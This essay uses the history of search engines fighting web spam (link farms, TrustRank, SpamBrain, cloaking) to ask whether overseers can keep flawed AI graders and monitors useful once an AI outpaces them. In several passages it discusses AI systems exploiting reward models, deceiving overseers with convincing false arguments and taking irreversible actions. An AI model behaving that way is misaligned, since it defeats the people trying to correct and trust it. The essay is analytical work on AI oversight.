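# Why search engines stay ahead of web spammers, and whether AI overseers can stay ahead of superhuman AI

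## The claim about search engines and the objection from stronger AI

Web search engines such as Google rank pages by signals that a computer can measure easily, for example the words on a page or the links that point to it. Higher-ranked pages get more visitors and advertising money, so many site owners work to raise their ranking. This work is called search engine optimization (SEO). Much of it is permitted and even useful, such as making a site faster. But SEO also includes web spam, which is pages, links or text made to rank higher, or to be recommended more, than their worth to users warrants. Search companies have fought web spam since the 1990s, and people still use search engines every day.

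AI developers have a problem that looks similar. They want honest and useful behaviour, which they cannot measure directly, so they score something they can measure. The overseer is whoever judges the behaviour, whether a person, a model or both. Developers commonly use a reward model, which they train to score outputs as people would and then use to grade another model during training. They also use monitors, which are models or programs that read another system's actions or reasoning and flag misconduct. Reward models and monitors both make mistakes, and training can push a system towards exploiting them. If search companies have kept flawed rankings useful by repairing them repeatedly, perhaps AI developers can do the same with flawed graders and monitors. How far that inference holds depends a good deal on whether search companies or spammers were stronger, and in what respect.

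### From keywords to links

In a comment on Richard Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the example of someone looking for an omelet recipe in the early days of the web. No program of the time can tell whether a recipe is good, but programs can count how often a page contains the word "omelet", so an engine like AltaVista ranks pages by keyword. The word count is a proxy, a measurable signal used in place of the quality one wants. At first it works well, apart from the occasional page that quotes the saying about omelets and broken eggs.

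Then searchers come to rely on the engine, and a Viagra seller notices that he can paste "omelet" into his sales page a few hundred times. Hardly any such pages existed before, because nobody had a reason to write one. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that any statistical pattern in past data is liable to "collapse" when someone starts using it to steer what people do.

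Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its noise, which they regard as unavoidable. Pushing the proxy to extreme values can lead to cases where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. The person who sets the rule can break that relationship by intervening, and so can another agent with its own goals. Web spam is the fourth kind, though spammers often use the other mechanisms too. For example, a page that repeats the word "omelet" five hundred times has an extreme value that did not occur naturally on the web.

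Google's answer was to rank pages by the links pointing to them. A site owner can type any word on his own page, but someone else has to decide to link to it, and cooks tend to link to recipes that worked. Google's PageRank formula also gives more weight to links from pages that rank well. Spammers responded with link farms, groups of sites that exist to link to one another, and Google changed its rules again. The correction loop is this cycle, in which someone finds an exploit and the defender notices it and closes it by changing the proxy or its enforcement.

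The move from keywords to links came from a competitor, Google, rather than from AltaVista repairing its own formula. *We will survive Google Zero* (2025), a personal blog post, recalls that AltaVista beat its rivals on speed and that Google then made everything else obsolete on relevance. Part of the correction came from users who switched engines, which they could do because they could tell when a search had failed. Someone looking for a recipe who lands on a drug advertisement, for example, knows at once that the result is wrong.

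### The argument and its premises

Set out in steps, the optimistic argument runs:

1. Search engines rank pages by flawed proxies, and spammers optimize against those proxies.
2. The companies that run the engines notice the exploits and close them.
3. Under this regime web search has stayed useful for decades.
4. AI oversight has the same structure, with flawed graders and monitors, a system that training pushes towards whatever scores well, and developers who can make repairs.
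5. So developers can keep flawed measures of AI behaviour useful by continual correction.

The objection targets step 4:

6. The loop worked in search because the engine was the stronger party, with far more money, engineers and data than any one spammer.
7. An AI system may become more capable than the people and models that oversee it. (The difference is the capability gap. The reversal is the point at which the optimizing side overtakes the side correcting it.)
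8. So the history of search is evidence about oversight before the reversal, and gives little guidance about oversight after it.

The claim in step 3, that search has stayed useful, is less secure than it sounds. *Is Google really getting worse?*, an article in the trade publication Search Engine Land, treats whether Google's results have declined as an open question. The most popular complaint it lists is that Google favours its own properties, and it cites an analysis in which Google-owned properties gained search traffic in 50 of 57 cases. A search company's own interests can also move its rankings away from what users want, and defeating spammers would not fix that. The optimistic argument can still hold if "useful" means only that people find pages better with the engine than without it, but not if it means much more.

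Step 6 has a different weakness, because "stronger" covers several things that need not go together. A capability advantage is one side's lead over the other, and it has at least five parts:

- Resources: the money, computing power and staff that each side can call on in total. Google has far more than any single spammer. Whether it has more than all of them together, on the problem of spam, is a separate question.
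- Skill: how good each side is at inventing exploits or at recognizing them. In the classic years of web spam both sides were people with ordinary programming tools.
- Information: what each side knows and the other does not. The engine's staff know the ranking formula, and the spammer knows which of his pages are fake.
- Authority to change the rules. Google can rewrite its formula or drop a site from the results, and a spammer can do neither.
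- Effort per item: how much work each side can spend on a single page or, in AI, on a single model output.

The objection from stronger AI is mainly about skill, and to some extent about information. Developers would still have the authority to retrain or withdraw a model, at least at first, but they need to know when to use that authority. The AI researcher Sam Bowman notes in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that many of the worst-case scenarios for deceptive AI agents depend on models convincing people of untrue things. An overseer deceived in this way might not know that anything was wrong, even if it had all the power it needed to intervene.

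### Google as the underdog

On effort per item, the spammer has the lead. Alexandros Marinos, then a doctoral student, argued this in a 2010 essay on the forum LessWrong, *Is Google Paperclipping the Web?* (The title alludes to a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips because paperclips are all it values.)

His reasoning starts from why search engines use proxies for quality, such as links or keywords. An engine that could examine every page properly, and had a good enough definition of quality, would judge quality directly, but it has billions of pages to get through. A manipulator has only his own pages, and can put many more hours of human and machine time into each than the engine can spend judging it. The engine's designers therefore target manipulation that is common and easy to recognize, and knowingly let subtler cases pass. But Marinos says the engine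 also has two advantages, because it makes the final judgment and can change the rules without warning.

His main example was Demand Media, a "content farm" that paid about $5 an article and expected its writers to produce five an hour, on subjects it chose by mining records of what people searched for. The articles were original and written by humans, so rules against copied text or link farms did not apply to them. Google could have removed such sites by hand, but Marinos observed that it had not been willing to, and a defender's authority does little good on cases it has decided not to look at. *Google's Algorithmic Ideology* (2012), written two years later, gives some idea why Google was unwilling. It describes a company with a long-standing disdain for manual curation, whose critics complain repeatedly that it is hard to get a meaningful response about a single site.

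A commenter who did SEO for a living said the idea that Google was at a computational disadvantage was new to him. Google looked overwhelming to any one practitioner, and people on his side of the trade told each other stories about link farms it had found and banned. He and Marinos are both right, because Google is far larger than any one spammer but can spend almost no time on any one page.

Surprise is a weaker advantage than it seems, because outsiders can work out a secret formula by testing it. When another commenter suggested that owners of profitable sites would hesitate to risk a penalty, Marinos answered that they could test tricks on throwaway sites, then use the successful ones on established sites. Secrecy still seems to slow spammers down. Matt Cutts, who worked on web spam at Google, published a blog post, *An interesting essay on search neutrality*, that includes a warning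 that spammers will win if search algorithms become fully public.

Marinos thought that a search engine using several proxies is in effect using one complicated proxy, which is harder to game but more profitable for the few who manage it. A commenter on his follow-up, *beyond optimization by proxy*, proposed multiplying the measures instead of adding them. For example, a page that scores 9, 0.5 and 0.5 on three measures beats a page that scores 3 on each if the scores are added (10 to 9), but loses if they are multiplied (2.25 to 27). With multiplication, a spammer would have to fake every measure at once, which is harder, though the arithmetic doesn't rule it out.

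The most useful reply came from a Google employee who did not work on search, and who pointed to the logs of what users do. Page owners write the text and can arrange the links, but they do not control how visitors behave after they click. If people who open the top omelet page keep coming straight back to try the next result, something is wrong with the top page, however good its links. The logs let Google spot manipulation after the fact and test whether a proposed change would have improved past results. Marinos asked what would stop spammers from faking the users too, especially on rare searches, where there are few real visits to outweigh the fake ones. The employee's informed guess was that some had tried and that most would go back to easier tricks. Still, the logs add a signal from visitors, who have no stake in a page's rank, and this helps a search engine cope when spammers put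 more work into individual pages than it does.

### How much search a judge can withstand

Ngo's post, of 15 January 2021, is about a training method called debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a human judges who won. The hope is that people can judge arguments about questions they could not answer unaided. Yudkowsky's comment under the post considers a simpler setup, in which an AI produces sentences and a person rates each from 1 to 100 for how good and useful it seems. Yudkowsky grants that the AI cares only about the next rating and does not try to seize the rating button. He thinks the scheme fails anyway, because the human ability to recognize a good argument is "only rated to withstand up to a certain intensity of search". People evolved among persuaders of roughly human ability, and a system that finds higher-rated sentences than a person could is therefore searching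 harder against the judge than a person would.

He uses the omelet story as an illustration and works through it with numbers. A page's proxy score U is its true quality V plus an error D. If V and D are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, then the expected quality of a page with score u is u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(D)), where "var" is the variance, a measure of spread. If both variances are 1, a page that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. If the variance of the error is 10 instead, a page that scores 11 has an expected quality of only 1. Most of its score is error, but its expected quality is still above the average of zero.

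Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Goodhart's Curse* likewise reports Garrabrant's observation that if the proxy and the goal are positively correlated and follow a joint bell curve, picking the highest proxy score is still the best way to get a high value of the goal. Problems arise when the error is much larger in some regions than in others, because searching for high scores then leads to the regions where the proxy is most wrong. A page of nothing but "omelet" lies in such a region, and a spammer had to think of it. *Goodhart's Curse* predicts that the problem will grow with the power of the AI, which can search a larger space and find smaller loopholes.

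Ngo replied that he agreed with more or less all of this. He hoped that debate would raise the complexity of the arguments people can reliably evaluate, and that it would fail only after researchers had used it to find something that scales further. But he had no strong intuition about whether this hope was justified. Another commenter, William_S, suggested a way around the problem for some subjects. If the AI may output only single steps of a mathematical proof, and the judge checks each step without seeing the others, harder theorems need more steps but not harder ones. A weak judge could then check each step properly. Nobody in the thread knew whether arguments outside mathematics could be divided this way.

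Yudkowsky's case rests on evolution and statistics rather than experiments, and his account of the web stops at the fall of AltaVista. The optimistic argument begins with that fall, when users left for a search engine with better rankings. But it is hard to see who would take the place of those users when the flawed proxy is human judgment itself. Charlie Steiner, also commenting on the post, made a similar point. People could try to patch human judges, for instance with computer assistants, but he argued that whoever does this must already know which of the judges' reactions are mistakes, and would then be supplying all the useful judgment themselves.

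### What a spammer earns before Google catches him

A toy model shows why a defender who is outworked on every page can still win. The figures are invented. Let a spam site earn v dollars a day, let it survive T days before the engine removes it, and let it cost c dollars to set up. The spammer's profit is then

v × T − c.

If a spam site earns v = $200 a day and costs c = $2,000, it makes a profit of $4,000 if it lasts 30 days and loses $600 if it lasts 7. The break-even point is c / v, or 10 days, so a spammer who expects a site to last less than that should expect to lose money.

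The defender does not have to catch everything. Suppose the engine removes nine sites in ten after 7 days and the tenth lasts the full 30. The average site then lasts 9.3 days and loses the spammer $140. If the engine catches only eight in ten that early, the average life rises to 11.6 days and the spammer makes $320 a site. Speed matters more here than perfect detection, which fits the argument of the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, whom Cutts quotes in *An interesting essay on search neutrality*. Grimmelmann calls SEO "an endless game of loopholing" and warns that a ban on adjusting results by hand would stop engines from closing loopholes quickly. The defender also has to get faster when the cost c falls. If a new tool cuts it from $2,000 to $400, the break-even point drops to 2 days, and removing sites after 7 days no longer makes spam unprofitable.

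The model assumes that someone eventually notices each exploit, so that T is finite and the defender can work on reducing it, and that the damage stops at T and can be undone. Both assumptions are fair for most web spam, where a user wastes a minute on a bad page and the engine can rank it lower the next day. They are much less safe for an AI system more capable than its overseer. If no judge ever sees through a false argument, T is not finite, and if a system does something irreversible, catching it the next day does not help.

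## Link farms against PageRank

Google began ranking pages by links, and spammers responded with link farms. Outsiders can check this round of the correction loop because Google's founders published the formula for PageRank, whereas search companies keep most of their ranking signals secret. Anyone can use the formula to calculate how much a link farm raises the PageRank of its owner's site and how much a given repair reduces that gain.

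### The random surfer

Brin and Page described Google, then a prototype at Stanford University, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. They explained PageRank by imagining a "random surfer" who clicks links at random. Every so often he gets bored and jumps to a random page on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of his time he spends on it in the long run.

Let c be the probability that he follows a link, usually 0.85, so that he jumps with probability 1 − c. (In the toy model of spam profits above, c stood for a cost.) If the web has N pages, the score of page i is

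p(i) = c × [sum of p(j) / out(j) over all pages j that link to i] + (1 − c) / N,

where out(j) is the number of links on page j. Each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to, and the factor c shrinks every share a little. The last term is what a page gets from random jumps. Every page gets it, even one that nobody links to, so the lowest possible score is 0.15/N. Each score depends on other scores, but a computer can start from a guess and apply the equation repeatedly until the numbers settle. Brin and Page could do this for 26 million pages in a few hours on a medium-sized workstation.

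Brin and Page took the idea for PageRank from academic citations, since people linked to web pages for much the same reasons that researchers cite papers. Search engines then made little use of links, so hardly anyone had a reason to add one to influence rankings. They pointed out that Yahoo's home page probably wouldn't link to a poor or broken page, so even one link from it was good evidence that a page was good. They reported that for most popular subjects, a search that matched only page titles worked very well once PageRank ranked the results.

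They also knew that companies already specialized in misleading search engines for profit, and that site owners had abused hidden descriptive text so much that engines could not rely on it. Links looked safer, and Google claimed early on that its engine was immune to tampering with page contents, according to *Adversarial Web Search*, a survey of research on web spam (Castillo and Davison, 2011).

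### What a thousand empty pages are worth

Spammers can exploit the last term of the equation, which gives every page (1 − c)/N even if no other page links to it. A spammer can create pages for almost nothing. To collect these small amounts, he sets up k "boosting pages" that link only to a target, the page he wants people to find. The target links back to all k boosting pages.

Let p be the target's score, b the score of each boosting page, and λ the score that arrives at the target through links from outside the farm. Each boosting page gets 1/k of what the target passes on, plus its share of random jumps:

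b = c × p / k + (1 − c) / N.

The target gets the outside score, everything the boosting pages pass on, and its own share of random jumps:

p = λ + c × k × b + (1 − c) / N.

Putting the first equation into the second gives p = λ + c²p + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N, and solving for p gives

p = λ / (1 − c²) + (ck + 1) / ((1 + c)N).

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005) state the same result as a theorem in *Link Spam Alliances*, in slightly different notation. Their λ is the outside score before it is multiplied by c, so their multiplier is c/(1 − c²), or about 3.06. Here λ is the score that arrives after that multiplication, so the multiplier is 1/(1 − c²), or about 3.6.

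With c = 0.85 and k = 1,000, the second term is 851/1.85, so the target scores about 460/N even if nobody outside the farm links to it. A page with no inbound links scores 0.15/N, about 3,000 times less. A page that scores 1/N and links to ten others passes on 0.085/N through each link, so the target would need about 5,400 links from such pages to reach 460/N without the farm.

The multiplier of 3.6 comes from the links back to the boosting pages. When one unit of score reaches the target, c² of it returns after one trip through the boosting pages, c⁴ after a second trip, and so on, for a total of 1 + c² + c⁴ + … = 1/(1 − c²). A single boosting page would be enough to produce this multiplier, and the other 999 are there to collect random jumps.

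Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina also prove that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score. But two spammers can both do better by cooperating. Suppose each has a farm of 1,000 pages, and the two targets link to each other instead of to their boosting pages. Each target's score then rises from 460/N to 851/N, because neither target passes score back to its boosting pages. In larger groups the gains can be uneven. When ten farms of 1,000 to 10,000 pages connect their targets in a ring, the owner of the largest farm loses and would do better to leave or to charge the others. A search company that is far richer than any one spammer may therefore face groups of them, though the members of a group have to agree on terms.

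The two researchers wrote that spammers already used all of these techniques widely, and that the paper's contribution was to formalize and compare them. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Link Spam Alliances Paper Shows Old School Techniques* (2005), a practitioner describes stopping after the paper's introduction and starting a forum thread about old methods. But the old methods worked. Castillo and Davison cite a study of 100 million pages in which 11 of the top 20 by PageRank had got there through link manipulation.

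### TrustRank

Brin and Page had mentioned a possible repair in passing. The random jumps could go to one page, or to a chosen group of pages, and they thought this could make it "nearly impossible" to mislead the system deliberately. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, developed the idea into a method and tested it. Their starting point is that good pages seldom link to spam, because their authors have little reason to. (Spam pages often link to good ones, so the reverse does not hold.) The method has four steps:

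1. Rank all sites by how much of the web one can reach from them. The researchers did this by running PageRank with every link reversed, so that a site scores well if it links to many sites that in turn link to many others.
2. Have a person inspect the sites at the top of this list and keep only the reputable ones, which become the "seeds".
3. Run PageRank again with the links the right way round, but send every random jump to a seed. With s seeds, each gets (1 − c)/s from jumps, and every other site gets nothing.
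4. Use the result as a trust score. Trust divides at each site and shrinks with each link, so a site many links away from any seed gets very little.

With this change, the boosting pages have no score to pass on, because all they had came from random jumps. The whole term (ck + 1)/((1 + c)N) therefore disappears. The target's score is now λ/(1 − c²), where λ counts only score that started at a seed. If no trusted site links into the farm, the target scores zero, however many pages the spammer has.

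Under TrustRank, a farm still multiplies any trust that leaks in. Suppose for simplicity that outside links bring the target 10/N under both methods, and the farm multiplies this to 36/N. The target then scores 460/N + 36/N = 496/N under PageRank, but only 36/N under TrustRank. A link from a trusted site is therefore worth 3.6 times as much to a spammer with a farm as to someone with a single page.

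The researchers tried the method on AltaVista's August 2003 index, whose several billion pages they grouped into about 31 million sites. The first step turned up a lot of spam, because spammers had copied an entire public web directory, and each copy linked to a great many sites. The researchers took the top 25,000 sites and kept the roughly 7,900 that were listed in a major directory. They inspected 1,250 of these by hand and accepted 178 as seeds, or one for every 174,000 sites in the index. Each seed had to have an identifiable institution behind it, such as a government body, a university or a company, so that the site was unlikely to deteriorate soon.

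For the evaluation, the researchers ranked the sites by PageRank, split them into 20 groups that each held 5% of the total score, and drew 50 sites from each group. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, and 135 of those were spam. The second group contained the sites ranked roughly 87th to 751st out of 31 million, and almost 20% of the usable sites drawn from it were spam. When the researchers grouped the sites by trust score instead, the top five groups contained virtually no spam, and spam sites from the second PageRank group fell by seven groups on average.

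The results are much weaker further down the ranking. If an engine had accepted only the top ten trust groups, 86% of the accepted sites in the sample would have been good. But 82% of the whole sample was good, and this cut would have excluded 45% of the good sites. More than 13 million sites had no inbound links, and TrustRank cannot separate the good ones from the bad. It mostly cleans up the top of the ranking, where people look.

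The evaluation also depends on one person's judgment. Gyöngyi classified the sample himself, after watching search company experts at work, because no expert could spare the weeks it would take. This is less of a worry because Castillo and Davison report that TrustRank was also very effective at demoting spam in later studies.

An engine that computes both scores can also find farms from the difference between them. In the example above, 460 of the target's 496 units, or 93%, disappear when the jumps go only to vetted sites. An honest site with links from reputable places loses much less. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina report that a detector based on this difference flagged 25,000 of the 31 million AltaVista sites, and that about 95% of those were targets of very large farms. The detector misses targets that get most of their score from outside links.

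### Changing what a page is worth

It is hard to credit the repair to greater skill, because spammers were running link farms before anyone published the mathematics. Their copied directories would also have spoiled the first step of TrustRank if the researchers had not noticed them.

Search engines had better information than spammers. An engine can see every link it has crawled, whereas a spammer sees only his own pages and the search results. Even crude statistics on all those links can expose a farm. For example, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a study that looked for link counts shared by far more pages than the usual distribution would predict. Most of the pages with those counts were spam from large farms, because spammers had generated them by machine to the same pattern. Castillo and Davison add that because the ranking method is secret, a spammer's best strategy is to try to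 game every signal he thinks an engine might use.

The search engine's main advantage was that it decided how much each page was worth, however many pages a spammer made. TrustRank cuts the value of a new page from 0.15/N to zero, and using it takes the engine a new calculation and some weeks of inspection. Davison (2009), in *The Potential for Research and Development in Adversarial Information Retrieval*, compared the contest to a chess game with constant opportunities to change the rules.

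TrustRank also helps with effort per item, where Marinos had found the engine at a disadvantage. Nobody can inspect 31 million sites properly, but a person can inspect 1,250, and the links then extend his judgments to sites he has never seen. This works only if good sites avoid linking to bad ones and the inspector can recognize a bad site when he looks at it. Gyöngyi and colleagues say that most people can easily spot blatant spam, but concede that other cases are subjective. If a spam site passed inspection, the method would send random jumps straight to it. To copy the method, an AI developer would need some outputs that overseers can judge correctly, and an equivalent of links to extend those judgments to the rest. Outputs that overseers can judge correctly get harder to find as the capability gap grows.

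University researchers also helped search companies. *Inside PageRank* (Bianchini, Gori and Scarselli, 2005) cites papers on "search engine persuasion", another name for web spam, from as early as 1997. Davison credits Broder with coining "adversarial information retrieval" in 2000, and the field had its own workshop, AIRWeb, from 2005. By 2011 Castillo and Davison cited about 250 publications. Spammers could read these papers too, but Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina argued that spammers already knew the techniques. Davison complained that the field mostly reacted to immediate problems and had done little to predict what spammers would do next.

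### Links from real sites

Once new pages are worth nothing, a spammer has to raise λ by getting links from already trusted sites. To get his 460/N back, he needs about 128/N from outside, which the farm will multiply by 3.6. A respectable page that scores 100/N and has 50 links passes on 1.7/N through each, so he needs about 75 such links, which he cannot produce by copying a file.

Spammers can get some links for little money. They can post them on message boards and in blog comments, or set up what Gyöngyi and colleagues call a honey pot. This is a set of useful pages that attracts honest links and contains hidden links to spam. Defenders can make both methods less rewarding. A blog's owner can mark links in comments as "nofollow", which tells search engines not to treat them as recommendations. A honey pot only works if the spammer publishes something people want.

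The other main sources are more expensive:

- Bought links. The spammer has to find site owners willing to sell and may have to keep paying them. The sellers risk their own rankings if the engine finds out, and each additional seller is another person who knows about the deal.
- Hacked sites. Someone has to break into a site to plant the links, which takes skill and is usually a crime. The links last only until the owner notices and removes them.
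- Expired domains. When an owner lets a domain name lapse, old links to it often stay up, and whoever registers the name next inherits them. But there are only so many well-linked names for sale, buyers compete for them, and the links disappear as their authors notice that the site has changed.

Search engines can also make the farm more expensive. Castillo and Davison describe ranking methods that treat all the pages on one domain as a single page. Web pages are nearly free, but a domain name costs a few dollars, so a spammer who wants a thousand boosting pages to count separately has to buy a thousand domains.

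In the toy model of spam profits, if a site costs $6,000 instead of $2,000, it takes 30 days to break even instead of 10, so the search engine can take three times as long to catch each site and still make spam unprofitable. Each site may also earn less, since by 2011, according to Castillo and Davison, people in the field believed that PageRank contributed little to the final ranking of results compared with other factors.

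The engine loses the clear pattern that exposed link farms, because a paid link on a reputable site can look the same in the link graph as a sincere one. Even unpaid links from real people can mislead. Around the 2004 American presidential election, bloggers coordinated their links so that a search for "miserable failure" returned George W. Bush's home page first. They needed no fake pages, so vetting sites would not have stopped them. Google eventually dealt with such campaigns by revising its ranking system, and later began using SpamBrain, a machine-learning spam detector, against bought links.

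## Google's anti-spam operation, from inside and outside

SpamBrain, which Google launched in 2018, is one part of a much larger operation that starts before a page enters Google's index and continues after people have clicked on it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Google's yearly spam reports and from two Google engineers who described the ranking system during an antitrust case. A few outside research groups have also tested the search results by running the same searches for months and counting the spam.

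### Filters, staff and complaints

Google first checks pages for spam when its crawler, the program that fetches pages from the web, finds them. *How we fought Search spam on Google in 2020* (Google, 2021) describes systems that leave some pages out of the index at this stage. Other systems check again when someone searches, and keep suspected spam out of the top results. Staff take manual action against some of what still gets through, and use those cases to improve the automatic systems. Users can also report a bad result and the search that produced it.

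One case from that year went through the whole correction loop. Site owners can use Google's Search Console to ask Google to index a new page quickly. Spammers broke into badly secured sites, registered themselves in Search Console as the owners, and asked Google to index the many spam pages they had created on those sites. Google noticed and used machine learning to pick out the suspicious registrations.

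Google has published little about how SpamBrain works, but it says it trained the system in 2022 to recognize sites that build spam links and sites that exist to pass them on. SpamBrain then detected 50 times as many link-spam sites as in the previous link-spam update, according to Google (2023). It also got better at catching spam pages on the crawler's first visit, so Google doesn't have to store them.

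Changes to Google's ranking have to pass tests with people. More than 10,000 "search quality raters" around the world work from guidelines that Google publishes. In a side-by-side test, a rater sees two sets of results, one with a proposed change and one without, and says which is better and why. Google also tries changes on real users, usually 0.1% of them at first, and compares these users with a control group on measures such as what they click, how long they take to click and how often they give up.

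In 2023 Google ran 719,326 quality tests, 124,942 side-by-side experiments and 16,871 live experiments, and launched 4,781 changes, according to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*. For an earlier year, Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year* gives 130,336 quality tests and 1,653 launches. Between those years, quality tests grew more than fivefold and launches less than threefold. These figures cover all of search, and Google doesn't say how many of the tests concerned spam.

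### Signals that engineers can repair

In early 2025 Google's lawyers and an expert witness spoke to two Google engineers, Hyung-Jin Kim and Pandu Nayak, for the antitrust case. Notes from the calls became court exhibits, which the US Department of Justice published as *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) and *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Google was arguing that rivals could copy its ranking if it had to share its data, so both men had a reason to stress how much work had gone into the ranking. The notes still contain more detail than Google's public reports.

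Google uses more than 100 raw signals, and Kim said that engineers build almost all of them by hand. They look at the data, choose a function such as a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve that levels off), and set the thresholds. For most signals they fit the curve statistically to page contents, user clicks and raters' labels, but in extreme cases someone just picks the curve's midpoint. A curve that levels off also limits what a spammer gains by pushing a signal very high, since the five-hundredth "omelet" on a page adds almost nothing to its score.

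Engineers use raters' scores to help set the curves that score every page. Google states that raters' scores "do not directly impact ranking", which can still be true of any single page a rater looks at.

Kim said engineers built signals by hand so that they would know what to fix when something broke. He called this a big advantage over Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose machine-learned ranking he considered harder to repair. Nayak added that Google drops signals that perform poorly or lose their value as the web changes. Goodhart's law predicts such losses, and replacing one failing signal among a hundred is much easier than finding the fault in a single large model.

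Nayak also said that each top-level signal is a weighted sum of the logarithms of raw signals. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so Google's method resembles the proposal by Marinos's commenter to multiply measures instead of adding them.

Both engineers brought up content farms. Kim recalled farms that paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic. He started Google's page-quality team around 2008 to work out which sources were authoritative, so Google was working on the problem roughly two years before Marinos complained about Demand Media. According to Nayak, Google had judged quality partly by links, and the farms forced it to develop new signals.

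PageRank is still one input to the quality score. Kim described it as a measure of distance from a known good source, which sounds closer to TrustRank than to Brin and Page's random surfer model.

### Clicks as evidence and as a target

Kim named three fundamental signals: the links to a page, the words on it, and clicks. The click signal includes how long people stay on a page before they return to the results. A related system, Navboost, keeps 13 months of data on how often people click a given page for a given search, broken down by location and device type.

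Marinos had worried that spammers would fake the users in such logs, and Google seems to take the problem seriously. Nayak said Google avoids simply predicting clicks, because they are "easily manipulated" and a poor proxy for a good experience. Thirteen months of data should dilute a short burst of fake clicks, at least on a popular search.

Clicks can be misleading even when nobody is cheating. Nayak recalled an early signal that compared how often Google showed a link with how often people clicked it. But people tend to click whatever is at the top. Suppose two pages are equally good, but people click the first result 30% of the time and the second 15%. An engine that ranks by click rate will keep the first page on top, and the clicks will seem to confirm that ranking. A Google engineer corrected the signal to account for position. One way to do this is to divide each page's click rate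 by the usual rate for its position, which gives both pages in this example a score of 1.

### Who has more to spend

Google is far richer than any one spammer. Running its search engine cost $8.4 billion in 2020, not counting the revenue it shared with partners. The amount spent on fighting spam is not public, and even the number of engineers working on relevance is redacted in the published notes of Kim's call.

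Google's lead over everyone who wants to influence its rankings is much less clear. The whole SEO industry is hard to measure because much of the work happens inside companies that do other things. Affiliate marketing, in which a site links to products in online shops and earns a commission when a visitor buys one, gives a partial idea of its size. *The Impact of Online Affiliate Marketing on Web Search* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2022) cites a projection of $8 billion in affiliate sales in the United States for 2022, and an estimate that affiliates were behind 14% of German online sales in 2019. The US figure shows that a single business model in a single country involves sums similar to what Google spends on running search. It doesn't measure spending on spam, because many affiliate sites are honest and sales are not the same as money spent on SEO.

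Spammers spend far more per page than Google can, as Marinos argued. In 2020 Google found 40 billion spam pages a day, or about 14.6 trillion in the year. If it had spent its entire $8.4 billion on those pages, that would have been about 0.06 cents each. A content farm paid 50 cents for an article, more than 800 times as much. A program can produce a page for far less, though such pages are also easier for another program to recognize.

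Google's authority over its own rankings partly makes up for this, but other institutions can limit it. The European Commission has opened an investigation into Google's policy against "parasite SEO", in which outsiders publish pages on a reputable site to borrow its ranking. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* calls the investigation misguided and points out that a German court has upheld the policy.

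### What the catch counts can show

The table shows Google's headline figures for 2019 to 2022. The first row comes from Schwartz's *Google webspam report*, the third from Google (2022), and the others from the spam reports for 2020 and 2022.

| Year | Spam caught | Share Google called spam-free |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 25 billion pages a day | – |
| 2020 | 40 billion pages a day | more than 99% of visits |
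| 2021 | nearly 6 times as many sites as in 2020 | more than 99% of searches |
| 2022 | 5 times as many sites as in 2021 | more than 99% of visits |

The counts rose steeply, but the number of sites caught depends on two things:

sites caught = spam sites in existence × share detected.

Google could announce "six times more spam sites" either because its detection improved or because spammers built more sites. Suppose there are 1 million spam sites and Google detects 10% of them, catching 100,000 and missing 900,000. If detection improves to 60% the next year, it catches 600,000 and misses 400,000. If spammers instead grow the total to 6 million sites and detection stays at 10%, Google also catches 600,000 but misses 5.4 million.

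Together, Google's reported increases for 2021 and 2022 mean that it caught almost 30 times as many spam sites in 2022 as in 2020. If better detection explained all of that increase, Google could have caught at most about one spam site in 30 in 2020. But Google said at the time that very little spam reached its top results. Both statements can be true only if nearly all the missed sites ranked too low for anyone to see them, so a good part of the increase probably came from growth in spam itself.

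Google also changed its baseline. For 2021 it reported catching 200 times as many spam sites as when it started nearly two decades earlier. For 2022 it again reported 200 times as many, but compared with SpamBrain's launch in 2018. SpamBrain probably handled only a small part of the work at first, and much of the later growth probably came from extending it to more kinds of spam. Otherwise, given the fivefold rise in 2022, the figures would mean that the number of spam sites caught each year grew only about fivefold before SpamBrain's launch and 200-fold in the four years after it.

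The 99% figure is closer to what users care about, but it is Google's own estimate and uses its own definition of spam. Google wrote in its report for 2021 that some sites "narrowly avoid" breaking its guidelines while still manipulating rankings, and gave the example of product reviews that only reword the manufacturer's description. Such pages may not count as spam. A count of visits also leaves out people who saw bad results and clicked on none. Even 1% is a lot at this scale, at 10 million visits in every billion.

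An average over all searches can also hide spam in the searches that spammers care about. The figure could stay at 99% even if one search in every hundred led only to spam. In 2011, before SpamBrain existed, John, Yu and colleagues studied attackers who spread malware by breaking into legitimate websites and filling them with fake pages about trending topics. The researchers found at least one malicious link among the top results for 36% of the searches they sampled on Google and Bing.

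### Counterfeit handbags, 2013 to 2014

Wang, Der and colleagues (2014), in *Search + Seizure*, measured spam in one of the most lucrative areas of search, counterfeit luxury goods. From November 2013 to July 2014, they ran 100 searches a day for each of 16 brands or product types and examined the top 100 results. They chose searches that spammers were known to target, such as "cheap louis vuitton".

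The campaigns relied on "doorways", mostly hacked websites that ranked well and sent visitors on to a shop. The campaigns hid this by cloaking, which means showing one page to Google's crawler and another to a person. To find cloaked pages, the researchers fetched each result twice, once as a search crawler and once as an ordinary user, and compared the two. Some campaigns already evaded this test by serving everyone the same page and adding code that covered it with the shop when a browser displayed it. A crawler that read the page without displaying it would get only harmless text. The researchers therefore built a second crawler that displayed pages in full, but it was too slow to use on all the results.

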